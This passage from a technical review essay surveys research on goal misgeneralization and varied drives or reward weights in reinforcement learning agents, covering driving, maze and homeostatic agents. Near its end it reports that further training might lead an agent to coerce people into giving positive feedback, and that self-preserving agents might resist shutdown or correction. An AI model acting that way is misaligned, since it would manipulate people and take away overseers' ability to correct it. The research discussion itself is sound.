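&= \sum_i m_i\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Bigl[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_i(x_t)\Bigr] = \sum_i m_i V_i^{\pi}(x)
\end{aligned}$$

The first line is the definition of value, and the second moves the constant weights outside the expectation.

To illustrate this, Millidge and colleagues let an agent wander at random for 1,000 steps on a 6 × 6 grid with three different items, learning a separate map of values for each item. With all weights at 1, the sum of the three maps matched the map an ordinary learner got from the total reward. Changing the weights to 1, ½ and 0 immediately gave a new map.

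The essay adds that choosing the action with the highest combined value gives an optimal policy, and the paper describes instant generalization of the optimal value function. Neither claim follows from the proof, which has the same policy on both sides of the equation. Suppose a thirsty agent can go right to a guaranteed 6 units of water, or left to a fork with 10 units down one branch and nothing down the other. If its values come from moving at random, going left is worth 5 on average and going right is worth 6, so it goes right, even though it could have had 10 by going left and choosing the correct branch. Choosing the action with the highest combined value is never worse than continuing with the old policy, but it can be worse than following the best policy for the new weights.

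Learning the best policy for each need separately doesn't solve the problem either. In the corridor, the agent has time to reach either the food or the water. The best food policy earns 1 unit of food and the best water policy earns 1 unit of water, so the sum promises 2 to an agent that can get only 1. For any non-negative weights,

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_i m_i V_i^{\pi}(x) \;\leq\; \sum_i m_i \max_{\pi} V_i^{\pi}(x)$$

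and the two sides are equal only if a single policy is best for every need that has a positive weight.

The proof also assumes that the drives stay constant, so under the formula a tenth meal is worth as much as the first, apart from discounting. Reweighting also cannot separate food from a blue wall that always appears with it.

### Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning

Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel train the policy itself for many different weights, so they don't need to hold it fixed. Their method applies when the reward combines separately measurable components $c_1, \dots, c_k$, such as a robot's forward speed and the effort it uses:

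$$r_{\psi}(s,a) = f\bigl(\psi, c_1(s,a), \dots, c_k(s,a)\bigr)$$

Here $\psi$ is the reward specification. One specification, the *nominal* one $\psi^*$, describes the task that the designers care about. Training repeats these steps:

1. The agent acts using its policy for the nominal specification, $\pi(a \mid s, \psi^*)$.
2. The program stores each step in memory with its separate reward components, not just their total.
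3. It later draws a batch of stored steps and picks a specification for each one independently. By default this is the nominal specification half of the time and an alternative the other half.
4. It recomputes the reward for each step under the specification it picked.
5. It updates the policy $\pi(a \mid s, \psi)$ and the value estimate $Q(s, a, \psi)$, which both receive that specification as an input.

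One version creates alternative weights by multiplying each nominal weight by a random factor between 0.25 and 4. The factors are all positive, so a penalty never becomes a reward.

For example, suppose the nominal reward is the robot's speed minus 0.1 times its effort. A step with a speed of 2 and an effort of 5 earns 1.5. If the random factors multiply the speed term by 0.5 and the effort term by 4, the same step earns $0.5 \times 2 - 0.4 \times 5 = -1$. The agent learns that whether the step was good depends on the weights.

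A trainer could relabel a bodily need in the same way, but would also have to change the internal state the agent observes. In the earlier example, a meal earned +20 when the agent's energy was 4 and −4 when it was 10. To reuse a recording of the first meal as an example of the second, the trainer would set the energy to 10 before the meal and 12 after it, then recompute the reward.

Nauman and colleagues tested whether the extra rewards help with the nominal task, the only one they scored in their main experiments. They added the version with random factors to a strong existing method and ran it on 23 simulated control tasks, with ten random seeds. Final performance and average performance over training both improved by about 10%. Final performance also rose by 10% on nine tasks where the agent sees only camera images.

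The largest gain came from four tasks in which a simulated dog must stand, walk, trot or run. The agent reached 80% performance after about 200,000 steps, while the original method needed 2.3 times as many. The agent learned all four tasks at once. The alternative specifications were the other tasks' reward functions rather than random factors, so a recording of the dog walking could also teach the agent about running.

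The extra rewards help only if the agent is told which one applies. When the researchers withheld this information but kept the same rewards and data, performance fell across 18 tasks. The same problem arises when an agent's drive is hidden from it. Three ways of supplying the information worked about equally well, so its exact form seems to matter little.

The network also has to be large enough to benefit from the extra rewards. One with 0.3 million parameters gained nothing from them, while one with 2.5 million gained significantly. A trainer who adds drive states to a small agent may therefore see no benefit because the network is too small.

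In eight tasks with a simulated humanoid robot, Nauman and colleagues removed one alternative reward at a time and measured the effect on the nominal task. A reward's contribution ranged from a 5% loss in performance to a 10% gain, with an average gain of 2%. Rewards that correlated less with the nominal one tended to help more. A second need may therefore be more useful in training if it calls for different behaviour from the first, at least for performance.

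### Acting under varied rewards

In the standard method, the agent always acts for the nominal reward and only learns about the others. Nauman and colleagues also tried having the agent act on the varied rewards, drawing a new reward specification at every step. On the nominal task, this agent did worse than the standard version but slightly better than an agent trained on one reward.

Another experiment compared the method with preference-conditioned control, which also acts under many weights. Each agent had 500,000 steps of experience. The table lists each agent's average score over training on the nominal task, followed by its score on alternative tasks.

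| Simulated body | Trained on one reward | Acts for the nominal reward, learns from many | Acts for many rewards, learns from many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 790 / 240 | 828 / 633 | 807 / 797 |
| Dog | 420 / 162 | 441 / 324 | 238 / 230 |
| Humanoid | 99 / 48 | 154 / 130 | 138 / 136 |

Acting for many rewards improved scores on the alternative tasks for the walker and, slightly, for the humanoid, but somewhat reduced nominal performance for both. For the dog, it reduced both alternative-task scores and nominal performance. The dog is hard to control, and the agent may have spread its limited experience over too many objectives to get good at any of them.

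Relabelling alone can still make an agent steerable. In three tasks, the researchers asked trained agents to run at a particular speed, stand at a particular height, or put more or less weight on saving effort. Agents trained on one reward scored an average of 0.26 on these alternative objectives, while agents that had also learned from relabelled experience averaged 0.58. Scores were lower for objectives further from the nominal task, because the agent had recorded less relevant experience.

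### What relabelling leaves unchanged

Relabelling changes the reward for a recorded step, but not where the agent went or what it saw. Suppose the nominal reward in the corridor is for food and the agent has learned to go right. Its memory consists mostly of trips to the right. If the trainer relabels half of these as trips by a thirsty agent, the relabelled trips earn nothing, which is evidence against "always go right". But few recordings show what happens on the left, so the agent may have to guess that water is there.

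The recordings also can't correct the side rule, "right when hungry, left when thirsty", because food is on the right in all of them. Similarly, relabelling the training levels in CoinRun could not produce a coin away from the end wall.

Relabelling gives up one possible benefit of changing needs, which is that they can take the agent to states where the proxy and the goal differ. An agent that always acts on hunger, and learns about thirst only from relabelled memories, will rarely reach those states. A trainer who wants to weaken proxies may therefore prefer to let the varied needs guide the agent's actions, even if the agent then performs somewhat worse on the main task. Nauman and colleagues didn't test for proxies, so it isn't known whether the benefit would justify the worse performance.

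One of their experiments on the dog tasks separates varied rewards from varied states. Some agents learned from their own experience, relabelled with the other tasks' rewards. Others also received recordings from agents trained on the other three tasks, which gave them four times as many steps, but they learned only from the nominal reward. Both groups outperformed agents with neither addition, and agents with both did best. New rewards and new states therefore each helped performance, but if a proxy coincides with the goal in every recorded state, only new states can expose it.

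### Extra states and value errors

Visiting more states can make an agent's value estimates less accurate. In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (*Reinforcement Learning Journal*), Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2026) trained agents to find a goal in a maze of four connected rooms. They then added a small number of random moves to the memory that the agents learned from. These moves were irrelevant to solving the training mazes, and training performance hardly changed. Performance in new mazes improved slightly, but the agents' value estimates became less accurate on average across the training mazes.

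A simpler task shows why irrelevant states can help. An agent starts at one of the four ends of a cross and has to reach the centre. Each starting position has its own background colour, so an agent that always takes the shortest route sees each colour with only one correct action. It can learn "on this colour, go down" without learning to look for the centre. If it also visits the other ends of the cross against the same background, each of the four actions is correct somewhere on every colour, so it can't choose the right action from colour alone. The test uses a white background, which the agent has never seen.

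Accuracy falls because the agent learns values partly from its own estimates of what comes next. In rarely visited states these estimates are often wrong, and training on them can introduce new false correlations. Weltevrede and colleagues responded with Explore-Go, a method that begins each training episode with a period of pure exploration. The agent then trains normally from wherever it ended up, so it gets real practice in the unusual states and its values there become more accurate. The method improved performance in unfamiliar situations on several benchmarks and with a range of training algorithms. The researchers say their results don't fully isolate or prove the trade-off between wider coverage and value error.

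Relabelled needs carry a similar risk. In the corridor, the agent would be estimating the value of going left when thirsty from very little experience. Switching the agent's need partway through an episode might work somewhat like Explore-Go, because the first need takes the agent somewhere it wouldn't otherwise go, and the agent then has to practise meeting the second need from there. This is a conjecture, since Weltevrede and colleagues varied the states and not the needs. They also measured success in new situations but did not check what the unsuccessful agents were pursuing.

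### Drivers with different priorities

The largest experiments with varied reward weights are in simulated driving. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) trained a driving policy in the GigaFlow simulator using *self-play*, in which an agent learns by interacting with copies of itself. The same network controls up to 150 road users on a shared map. Each road user draws its own weights for reaching its goal, avoiding collisions, staying in lane, obeying red lights and stop signs, and driving smoothly. It receives these weights as an input but can't observe the other road users' weights.

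Some of the resulting drivers are cautious, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against traffic. After training, a user can choose a driving style by setting the weights. For example, *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, a 2026 paper that uses the same scheme, fixes the weights to a "careful-driver" setting when the policy is in use.

After training on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving, the policy beat the best specialized systems on three driving benchmarks without training on any of them. When Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reduced the simulator's random noise and gave every driver reward weights that put safety first, the policy averaged more than 3 million km between incidents.

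*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) adopted the idea for BehaviorBench, a set of tests for driving policies. Each driver draws ten numbers at the start of an episode. Seven are reward weights, for example on collisions, comfort and reversing. The other three set how close the driver must get to its goal, how fast it may be going when it arrives, and how far from the centre of the lane it prefers to drive. The researchers turned one trained network into aggressive, normal and cautious drivers by changing only these numbers.

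Changing the reward weights mostly changed the driving style as intended. Among rule-based traffic, the aggressive driver had the most collisions and reached its goal most often. But the cautious driver collided slightly more often than the normal one, perhaps because its hesitation caused accidents.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) measured these effects in more detail with a policy trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Each car had a preferred position, drawn from up to 30 cm to either side of the lane centre, and most cars drove close to it. A single policy can therefore follow a target that changes from episode to episode. Dulberg and colleagues could not show this because their agents had fixed set points. However, lane position is easier to control than hunger and does not deplete on its own.

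Other weights had little effect over much of their range. The penalty for leaving the road varied from 0 to 1, but above 0.25 all cars avoided the road edge about equally well. A trainer who samples drives evenly could similarly spend most of training on drive states that call for the same behaviour, so it is worth checking that the behaviour varies.

The red-light penalty applied only when a car crossed a line in its own lane, and some cars avoided it by driving around the line in the oncoming lane. No choice of weights could fix this flaw, because the penalty for these cars was zero and would stay zero when multiplied by any weight.

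Distelzweig and colleagues found that policies trained without varied weights cope badly with unfamiliar traffic. These policies almost never caused collisions among copies of themselves, but caused them at least ten times as often among rule-based drivers, and longer training didn't reliably help. The researchers call GigaFlow's varied weights a compelling solution, but note that the approach requires enormous amounts of training and that someone still has to decide how to sample the weights.

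They did not test this solution against their own fixed-weight policies. They put drivers with varied weights among rule-based traffic, but only to compare the three styles with one another. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compared GigaFlow with systems that differ from it in many other ways, and Sisask and colleagues gave all their policies varied weights. No published study seems to compare otherwise identical policies, trained with and without varied weights, in traffic new to both.

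Even a favourable result from self-play would need careful interpretation, because varying the weights changes both what each driver is rewarded for and how the other drivers behave. For any one driver, the second change is domain randomization. To separate the two effects, a trainer could put a driver with fixed weights among drivers with varied weights and measure how much of the benefit remains.

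## What agents trained on several goals learn to pursue

The driving experiments measured how well agents drove, but not which goal they had learned. A few other experiments give agents several goals, or tell them their goal, and then test them in situations where each possible goal would lead them to a different place. These are the closest to a test of drive randomization, although none changes an agent's needs.

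### When the goal is part of the input

Telling an agent its goal does not always prevent goal misgeneralization. *Guide Your Agent with Adaptive Multimodal Rewards* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that learns to play CoinRun by imitating expert play. The agent receives a written instruction to collect the coin along with the game image, but it still often fails to do so when the coin is not in its usual place at the end of the level.

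The instruction doesn't help because it never changes. As Kim and colleagues point out, text that stays the same throughout a task gives the agent nothing to distinguish, so nothing in training teaches it to connect the word "coin" with coins. A drive input that always indicated hunger would be just as useless. Varying the input makes it informative, but the agent could still use it to follow the side rule, "right when hungry, left when thirsty".

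One remedy that reduced goal misgeneralization is to condition the policy on a reward signal from pre-trained encoders, which are networks that have already learned to interpret images and text. The encoders supply knowledge from outside the game about what the words refer to. A hunger level, by contrast, is only a number until training links it to something.

Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, studied a simple environment in which an explicit input could specify some goals but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and their choice was often inexplicable. They propose that this happens through *implicit goal conditioning*, in which subtle features of the environment determine which goal the agent pursues. If they are right, an agent trained with a drive signal may also respond to unintended signals.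 The robots that followed the background colour instead of the instruction are a crude example, because the researchers had deliberately built in the misleading cue.

### Training on one goal and then another

Brown and Young measured in much more detail what agents pursue after training on one or two goals. Their agents navigate 8 × 8 mazes to reach an object with a particular colour (black, red or blue) and shape (cross, diamond, plus or ring). An agent receives a reward of +1 for reaching the object, which ends the episode, and −0.1 for every other step.

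The researchers trained one agent on each of the 12 possible objects for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a different one of the eight red or black objects. The main analysis used these 108 agents, 12 with one goal and 96 with two. The researchers also trained 190 agents with a second, worthless object in the maze, for a total of 298.

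In the tests, each maze held two objects and the researchers recorded which one the agent reached first. Adding one colour and two shapes that no agent had trained on as goals brought the total to 24 objects, or 276 pairs. Each agent faced every pair in 100 mazes.

An agent trained on a single object could in principle do anything when it meets two unfamiliar ones. To find out whether its choices followed a pattern, Brown and Young gave each object a score $v$ for each agent and assumed that the agent chooses object $A$ over object $B$ with probability

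$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v_A - v_B)}}$$

This requires consistency. If an agent tends to choose red crosses over blue rings, and blue rings over black diamonds, it must also tend to choose red crosses over black diamonds. The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Leaving out near-ties, they predicted the more frequent choice correctly 89.73% of the time, averaged over all the agents, not just the main 108.

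In new situations, these agents act on a fairly stable ranking of objects, even though their training did not require them to rank anything.

### Which features the agents value

The rankings depend more on features than on whole objects, and some features matter much more than others. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. On average, shape mattered more than colour for agents with one goal. The cross was the strongest feature, and black, which is also the colour of the maze walls, was the weakest.

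Agents also kept values from the first stage of training through the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although it had received no reward for either feature for 3 million steps. Two-stage agents valued features that appeared only in the first goal far more than they would have without that first stage. Agents whose goals had included more distinct features pursued more kinds of object. Adding goals during training can therefore widen what an agent pursues without making its pursuit any more precise.

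When the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new one. After training on a red diamond and then a red cross, an agent valued red more than before but valued crosses far less than an agent trained on the red cross alone. This is probably because heading for red objects already earned reward in the second stage, so the agent had little to gain from learning about the shape. In some training runs, reward did not drop when the goal changed.

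Psychologists call a similar effect in animals *blocking*. If an animal has learned that a light predicts food, and a tone then begins to accompany the light, the animal learns little about the tone.

### How the values form

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a small model, which they call *latent policy gradients*. It replaces a network of 4.8 million parameters with ten hidden numbers, $w$, one for each colour and shape. An object's value is $\phi \cdot Sw$, where $\phi$ lists which features the object has and the matrix $S$ describes how readily the network learns each feature and how much it confuses one with another. Training on a goal changes $w$ in whatever direction makes the agent likelier to reach that goal. If training continues until nothing more changes, the new values are

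$$w' = w + \frac{\tau^{-1} - \phi \cdot Sw}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi \rVert^2}\, S^{\top}\phi$$

The numerator is the gap between the goal's present value and a target, $\tau^{-1}$. The rest of the formula divides that gap among the goal's features. If a feature the agent already knows gives the goal a high value, the gap is small, so the new feature's share of it is small too.

As a simplified example, suppose the network learns all features equally well without confusing them, the target is 1 and all values start at zero. Training on a red cross then assigns a value of 0.5 each to red and to the cross shape. The table compares this with other training histories, all calculated from the formula.

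| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Red diamond and red cross in constant alternation | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

In the second row, the diamond keeps its full value, red's value increases, and the cross gets half the value it would otherwise have had. Reversing the order swaps the values of the two shapes. If the goals had no feature in common, each feature would get its full value of 0.5 in either order. The real agents also showed strong order effects only when the goals shared a feature.

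The model predicts the agents' choices fairly well. Its average error, measured as the divergence between predicted and actual frequencies, was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for assuming that every outcome is equally likely. A version that considered only the last training stage had an error of 0.204, so the first stage matters too. The model also predicted the two-stage agents reasonably well when it was fitted only to agents with one goal.

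These results are limited because all the agents used one kind of network and one training algorithm in one kind of maze, and each agent had only one random seed. Averaging over many related agents partly makes up for the single seeds, but the comparison between the red cross and the red diamond is based on two training runs.

### Why shape won here and colour won earlier

In the 2022 maze, agents trained on a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line, so colour seemed to matter more than shape. Brown and Young found the opposite, which they attribute to convolutional networks, the standard kind for images. Earlier research had found that these networks favour shape when classifying objects. But the 2022 agents also used a convolutional network, so this can't be the whole explanation.

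Image resolution could be part of the explanation. Brown and Young drew every maze cell 16 pixels wide. The 2022 agents saw mazes of up to 25 × 25 cells in an image 64 pixels wide, so each cell in the largest mazes was less than three pixels wide, with hardly any room for a shape. But most agents still preferred the yellow gem in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's simpler 5 × 5 mazes, where the shapes were visible.

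A better explanation may be that agents have no general preference between colour and shape. Brown and Young's fitted model gave strengths of 8.9 for the cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for the diamond. If they had used only diamonds and red or blue objects, they might have concluded that colour dominates. Their averages also include black goals, which were hard to find by colour among black walls, and this pushes the result towards shape. A thin line may be a weak shape and yellow a strong colour, but nobody seems to have measured both sets of objects with the same network.

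In those mazes, the random seed alone could also change an agent's preference, so a trainer can't predict which feature of the food an agent will learn to value and should test several.

### Varying drives in blocks or mixing them

A trainer could keep an agent hungry for the first half of training and thirsty for the second, or draw a new need for each episode. The maze results are only indirect evidence about this choice, because Brown and Young did not tell their agents which goal applied. An agent that senses its need might store what it learns while hungry separately from what it learns while thirsty, which would reduce interference between the two.

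If the interference carries over, training in blocks is risky when the resources have something in common. Suppose food and water both come in bowls. An agent trained on food for the first half may learn to approach bowls in general, which would still earn reward in the second half whenever only water was available, so the agent would have little reason to learn what water looks like. It might also keep approaching food when it is only thirsty, just as the maze agents kept approaching blue objects.

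Mixing the needs removes the advantage of whichever came first, but not the advantage of the shared feature. In the last row of the table, red still has twice the value of either shape because every rewarded object was red. By the same reasoning, an agent that meets one resource at a time could keep valuing bowls above everything else, however often its need changes.

Offering both resources at once should help more. In the model, a worthless object in the maze pulls down the value of its own features whenever the agent might choose it. Take a red diamond as the goal and a red cross as the worthless object, and let $P_g$, $P_d$ and $P_0$ be the probabilities of choosing the goal, the other object or neither. Under the simplifying assumptions used for the table, the changes in the three values are proportional to

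$$\begin{aligned}
\text{diamond:}&\quad 1 - P_g\\
\text{red:}&\quad 1 - P_g - P_d = P_0\\
\text{cross:}&\quad -P_d
\end{aligned}$$

Once the agent nearly always goes to one object or the other, $P_0$ is close to zero and red stops gaining value, but the diamond shape keeps gaining value as long as the agent sometimes picks the wrong object. Food is like the worthless object when an agent is thirsty, and water is when it is hungry. Drive randomization with both resources in reach would therefore discourage an agent from relying on what they share, such as the bowls, but not from following the side rule.

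Order effects are only a limited reason to avoid training in blocks. A version of the model that ignored the order of training had an average error of 0.153, almost as low as the full model's 0.151. Brown and Young conclude that order effects are real but account for a fairly small part of the variation, and that their model may not capture them completely. The more important reason to mix needs may be that an agent trained in blocks gets no practice at switching between them.

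### How one network switches between targets

Some evidence on switching comes from inside a network trained on Heist, a maze game in which the agent collects up to three keys to open locks on the way to a gem. The keys always come in the order blue, green, red. In a test maze with no locks and each item at the end of its own arm, the agent could have walked straight to the gem, but it went for the blue key first about 93% of the time. The agent in Keys and Chests similarly kept collecting keys it had no use for.

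The same internal channels in the network responded to all the targets at different strengths, rather than each target having its own detector. Their overall level changed as the agent collected each key. Adding a constant to every activation in one layer redirected the agent. With an offset of +4.8 it went for the green key first in 94% of trials, and with −5.8 it chose the red key in 52%. It still navigated competently in both cases.

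In this network, the skill of reaching a target was largely separate from the choice of target, and a single number could change the choice. This is encouraging for drive inputs, because a hunger signal might only need to shift a similar internal level, without the agent having to learn a new policy for each need. But a target that shifts this easily could also shift when it shouldn't, as Dorn and colleagues suspect happens with subtle environmental features. The evidence is thin, because it comes mostly from one small network at one point in its training, and the offsets pushed the network's activations outside their normal range.

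### When training selects among existing policies

Reinforcement learning can also change which of several existing behaviours a system shows without changing the behaviours themselves. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built language models to show this in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They put a label, A or B, in front of each multiple-choice question in a set and trained a small model to imitate two characters. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and Bob does the reverse. After this stage, the model answered as each character about half the time.

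The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the model on questions with label A only, rewarding correct answers. The model behaved as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy under label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, while its accuracy on the same questions under label B fell from 0.40 to zero, even though it could still answer them. When the researchers trained on label B instead, the model behaved as Bob and its accuracy under label A collapsed.

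The mathematics behind this is short. Treat the model as a mixture of fixed policies, where policy $i$ has weight $w_i$ and earns average reward $r_i$ in training. The weights come from adjustable numbers $\eta_i$ by the usual softmax formula, $w_i = e^{\eta_i} / \sum_j e^{\eta_j}$. Training then changes each number at the rate

$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar r), \qquad \bar r = \sum_j w_j r_j$$

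A policy that gets less reward than the best one eventually loses all its weight. If two policies tie for best, both gain weight as long as worse ones remain, but the one that started with more weight gains it faster. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the ratio of its weight to the other's keeps increasing.

This result about ties applies to the corridor. Varying the agent's need lowers the reward of "always go right", so training removes that policy. The side rule and going to the needed resource still tie for best, and in this model whichever one the network initially favoured would extend its lead. By removing the worse policies, drive randomization would therefore also amplify the network's initial bias. The model is simplified, since a real network learns new behaviour as well as reweighting old behaviour.

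Broader training didn't solve the problem in the language models. A second experiment used six labels and 20 policies, each of which answered under three labels and refused under the other three. Training on labels A, D and F selected the one policy that answered under all three. Accuracy rose to about 60% on those labels and fell to zero on the rest. In a third experiment, the labels were years. Training on 2025 and then on 2026 improved the answers for each year in turn, but accuracy for 2027 stayed at zero.

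Barzdukas and colleagues' construction is simple and artificial, as they acknowledge. They planted the bad policies themselves, so the experiments don't show how often such policies arise in ordinary training. The effect also appeared in larger models, including one with 27 billion parameters, and in a version that replaced the labels with two different sets of questions. An agent trained with drive randomization could likewise behave well under every need in training but badly under a need, or a combination of needs, that training left out.

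### The state of the direct evidence

Studies that vary reward weights might also provide a direct test. Unlike Nauman and colleagues, Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew (2025) tested agents across changed environments in *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. One of their tasks is Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose usual reward combines forward speed, the effort it uses and a bonus for not falling. They trained some agents on that fixed combination and others on many different trade-offs between the components, all under the same randomized physics.

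In six test environments, several methods that trained agents on many trade-offs between goals scored much higher than the fixed-reward agent on the reward that agent was trained on. The fixed-reward agent had learned only one way of moving and failed in the hardest conditions. The best agent trained on many trade-offs leaned forward on normal ground, but stayed upright on a slippery floor when the weights on its goals gave more importance to body height.

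The comparison is less favourable to varied weights than it looks. Teoh and colleagues took the best result from many weightings in each environment, which in effect meant choosing the right weights for the conditions. They gave the fixed-reward agent the same number of attempts, but repeated attempts by one policy differ much less than attempts by many policies. They also measured only total reward, so a low score could mean that the agent was pursuing another goal or that it had just fallen over.

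Training with varied weights also didn't guarantee basic competence. In a version of Super Mario Bros., the researchers held out one stage that looked much like the ones they included in training. The agents achieved almost nothing on it, which suggests that they had memorized sequences for particular stages. An agent like that can't show goal misgeneralization, because it has no general skills to apply to the wrong goal.

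No published experiment on game-playing or simulated-robot agents seems to have compared goal misgeneralization in otherwise identical agents trained with and without varied drives, goals or reward weights. In the recent experiments that measure it, Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead varied the mix of levels, and Brown and Young varied the sequence of goals. A suitable comparison may exist for language models, since developers routinely train them on many tasks at once.

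The measurements for such an experiment already exist. To check whether a low score reflected goal misgeneralization, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also measured how well each agent did on levels where the proxy and the goal agree, and how much reward it would have earned for pursuing the proxy. They never used this proxy reward in training. In Keys and Chests, where the proxy is hard to define, they counted the keys the agent was carrying. No distinguishing level had more than three reachable chests, so an agent with more than three keys was probably collecting them for their own sake.

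The equivalent in the corridor would be to record where the agent goes as well as what it earns. An agent has learned the side rule if it reaches the resource it needs when the resources are on their usual sides, and walks just as directly to the wrong end after they are swapped. If it wanders instead, it has lost its skill.

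## What the drive signal does after training

After training, an agent no longer receives reward, but it still receives its drive as an input. For example, a delivery robot still reads its battery level after its designers have stopped scoring it. If the battery keeps falling at its usual charging place, the robot has evidence that the place no longer provides power. By contrast, the CoinRun agent that jumped against the end wall had no input showing that the reward was missing.

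Only needs give this kind of feedback, because a stated goal or a reward weight doesn't change when the agent eats.

### Noticing that the food has moved

Yoshida (2025), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation*, tested whether an agent can use its energy level to keep track of moving food. At each step the agent picks one of three arms, as on a row of slot machines, or rests. One arm holds food and delivers it 90% of the time. The food moves to a different arm with probability 0.01 per step, or about once every 100 steps. The agent's energy $x$ changes by

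$$x_{t+1} = x_t - 0.05 + 0.12\,I_t$$

where $I_t$ is 1 if the agent ate and 0 otherwise. The set point is 0, and reward is 100 times the fall in $x^2$, minus a small penalty for any action except resting. An episode ends after 2,000 steps, or earlier if energy reaches 1 or −1, which counts as death.

An agent that never eats falls from the set point to −1 in 20 steps. Even one that starts with as much energy as it can safely hold lasts only about 40 steps, so an agent that stays with one arm dies if the food moves away for long.

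Yoshida trained agents that differed in what they could observe, then froze their networks and measured how long they survived, averaging over 20 trials.

| What the agent observed | Survival in tests |
|---|---|
| Current energy | Failed to survive for long |
| Current energy and last action | Better |
| Last four energy levels and last action | Better still |
| Current energy, last action and last reward | Quickly learned to reach the 2,000-step limit |

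The agent that observed only its energy survived when the food happened to stay in one arm. An agent that also had a record of its last action could follow the food as it moved.

To learn from a failed attempt, an agent has to know that its energy fell and which arm it had just tried. It can't tell from an energy of −0.3 alone which arm was empty. An agent with no memory can respond to hunger by trying to eat, but it can't work out which arm to stop searching.

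It also needs to remember more than one attempt, because the correct arm is empty 10% of the time. By Bayes' rule, if an arm has just delivered food and then fails once, the chance that the food has moved is about 9%. The chance rises to about 53% after two failures in a row and about 92% after three.

The networks had a memory layer, which carries information from one step to the next, and Yoshida did not report results for an agent without it. The comparison therefore shows the value of recording actions, not of memory in general. The record matters because an agent in training draws its action at random from probabilities that the network produces, and those probabilities alone don't identify the action it took.

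Internal feedback is useful only if training has taught the agent to act on it. These agents had been rewarded for searching because the food also moved during training. An agent trained with the food always in one arm would have had no reason to learn to search, and might keep choosing that arm until it starved. Similarly, the sphere-following agent from Shah and colleagues kept following the wrong bot even though it could observe its negative rewards.

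In the corridor, that would mean including levels where the food isn't at its usual end and giving the agent time to try the other end. An agent that has learned to search when food moves might also search when another proxy fails, but Yoshida's experiment varied only the food's position.

### Learning after deployment

Yoshida's agents adapted without changing their network weights. If an agent instead keeps training after deployment, lower rewards than it predicted can reduce the value it assigns to a proxy. The agent can then learn to stop visiting an empty food bowl, but this learning comes too late if the first mistake can't be undone.

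*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* warns that further training can also fit an agent's motivations to the reward function too closely, so that the agent exploits the function's errors. For example, if human feedback is part of the reward, the agent might force people to give positive feedback.

An earlier experiment used need to control how fast a network learns. In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) trained a network to recognize handwritten digits. The digits also affected its *learning rate*, which sets how much each example changes the network. Digits from 0 to 4 lowered the rate, and digits from 5 to 9 raised it. Every 100 images, the network could "ingest" or reject the digit it had just classified. To decide, it simulated learning from recent images at both rates and chose the rate that gave better accuracy.

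Man and colleagues then repeatedly swapped the labels of two randomly chosen digits, so that the task kept changing. Without swaps, a network with a constant learning rate was slightly more accurate than the self-regulating one. With a swap every 100 images, the constant-rate network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the self-regulating network continued to improve. The self-regulating network raised its learning rate when swaps were frequent, but was slow to lower it when they became rare again.

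It isn't clear how much of this advantage came from need. The other networks had constant or randomly changing learning rates, so the comparison didn't include a network that chose its rate by testing it on recent images but didn't have to ingest digits. In the published pseudocode, the network's own guess about a digit determines which way the rate moves, so the rate moves in the direction that matches the guess even when the guess is wrong. Man and colleagues also didn't compare their method with standard optimizers that adapt their step sizes. Their network received correct labels throughout, whereas a deployed agent may have only its needs to guide it.

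### Does vulnerability make an agent learn causes?

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, make a broader argument for giving agents needs. Unless it acts, a vulnerable agent drifts towards states from which it can't recover. Over a long period in a changing world, it does best by keeping many options open, which requires understanding how its actions affect its surroundings and its own body. The researchers therefore expect such agents to learn causal models that carry over to new situations, instead of brittle links between observations and actions.

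This argument's weak step is to infer that an agent that needs to survive will learn causes. In a corridor where food is always on the right, an agent that follows the side rule can live indefinitely without learning that the food relieves its hunger. Vulnerability gives the agent a reason to correct a false belief only when acting on that belief harms it.

Christov-Moore and colleagues cite several experiments by others but report none of their own. In one, agents that used their internal states to switch between policies outperformed standard agents, especially in complex environments. In another, agents designed to keep their future actions varied went straight for food when their energy was low and explored otherwise. These results show that internal states can usefully guide behaviour, but not whether the agents had learned causes or proxies.

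Some of the cited evidence also limits the paper's claim that vulnerability can lead agents to care for others. In an experiment where two agents each had to maintain their own internal balance, an agent helped its partner only when the partner's needs were part of its own drive. Seeing the partner's condition was not enough. This suggests that designers would have to specify whose needs count rather than rely on shared vulnerability.

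Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent motivated to preserve itself might resist being shut down or corrected, but they think powerful agents with no stake in the world may be more dangerous.

### Drives as a means of control

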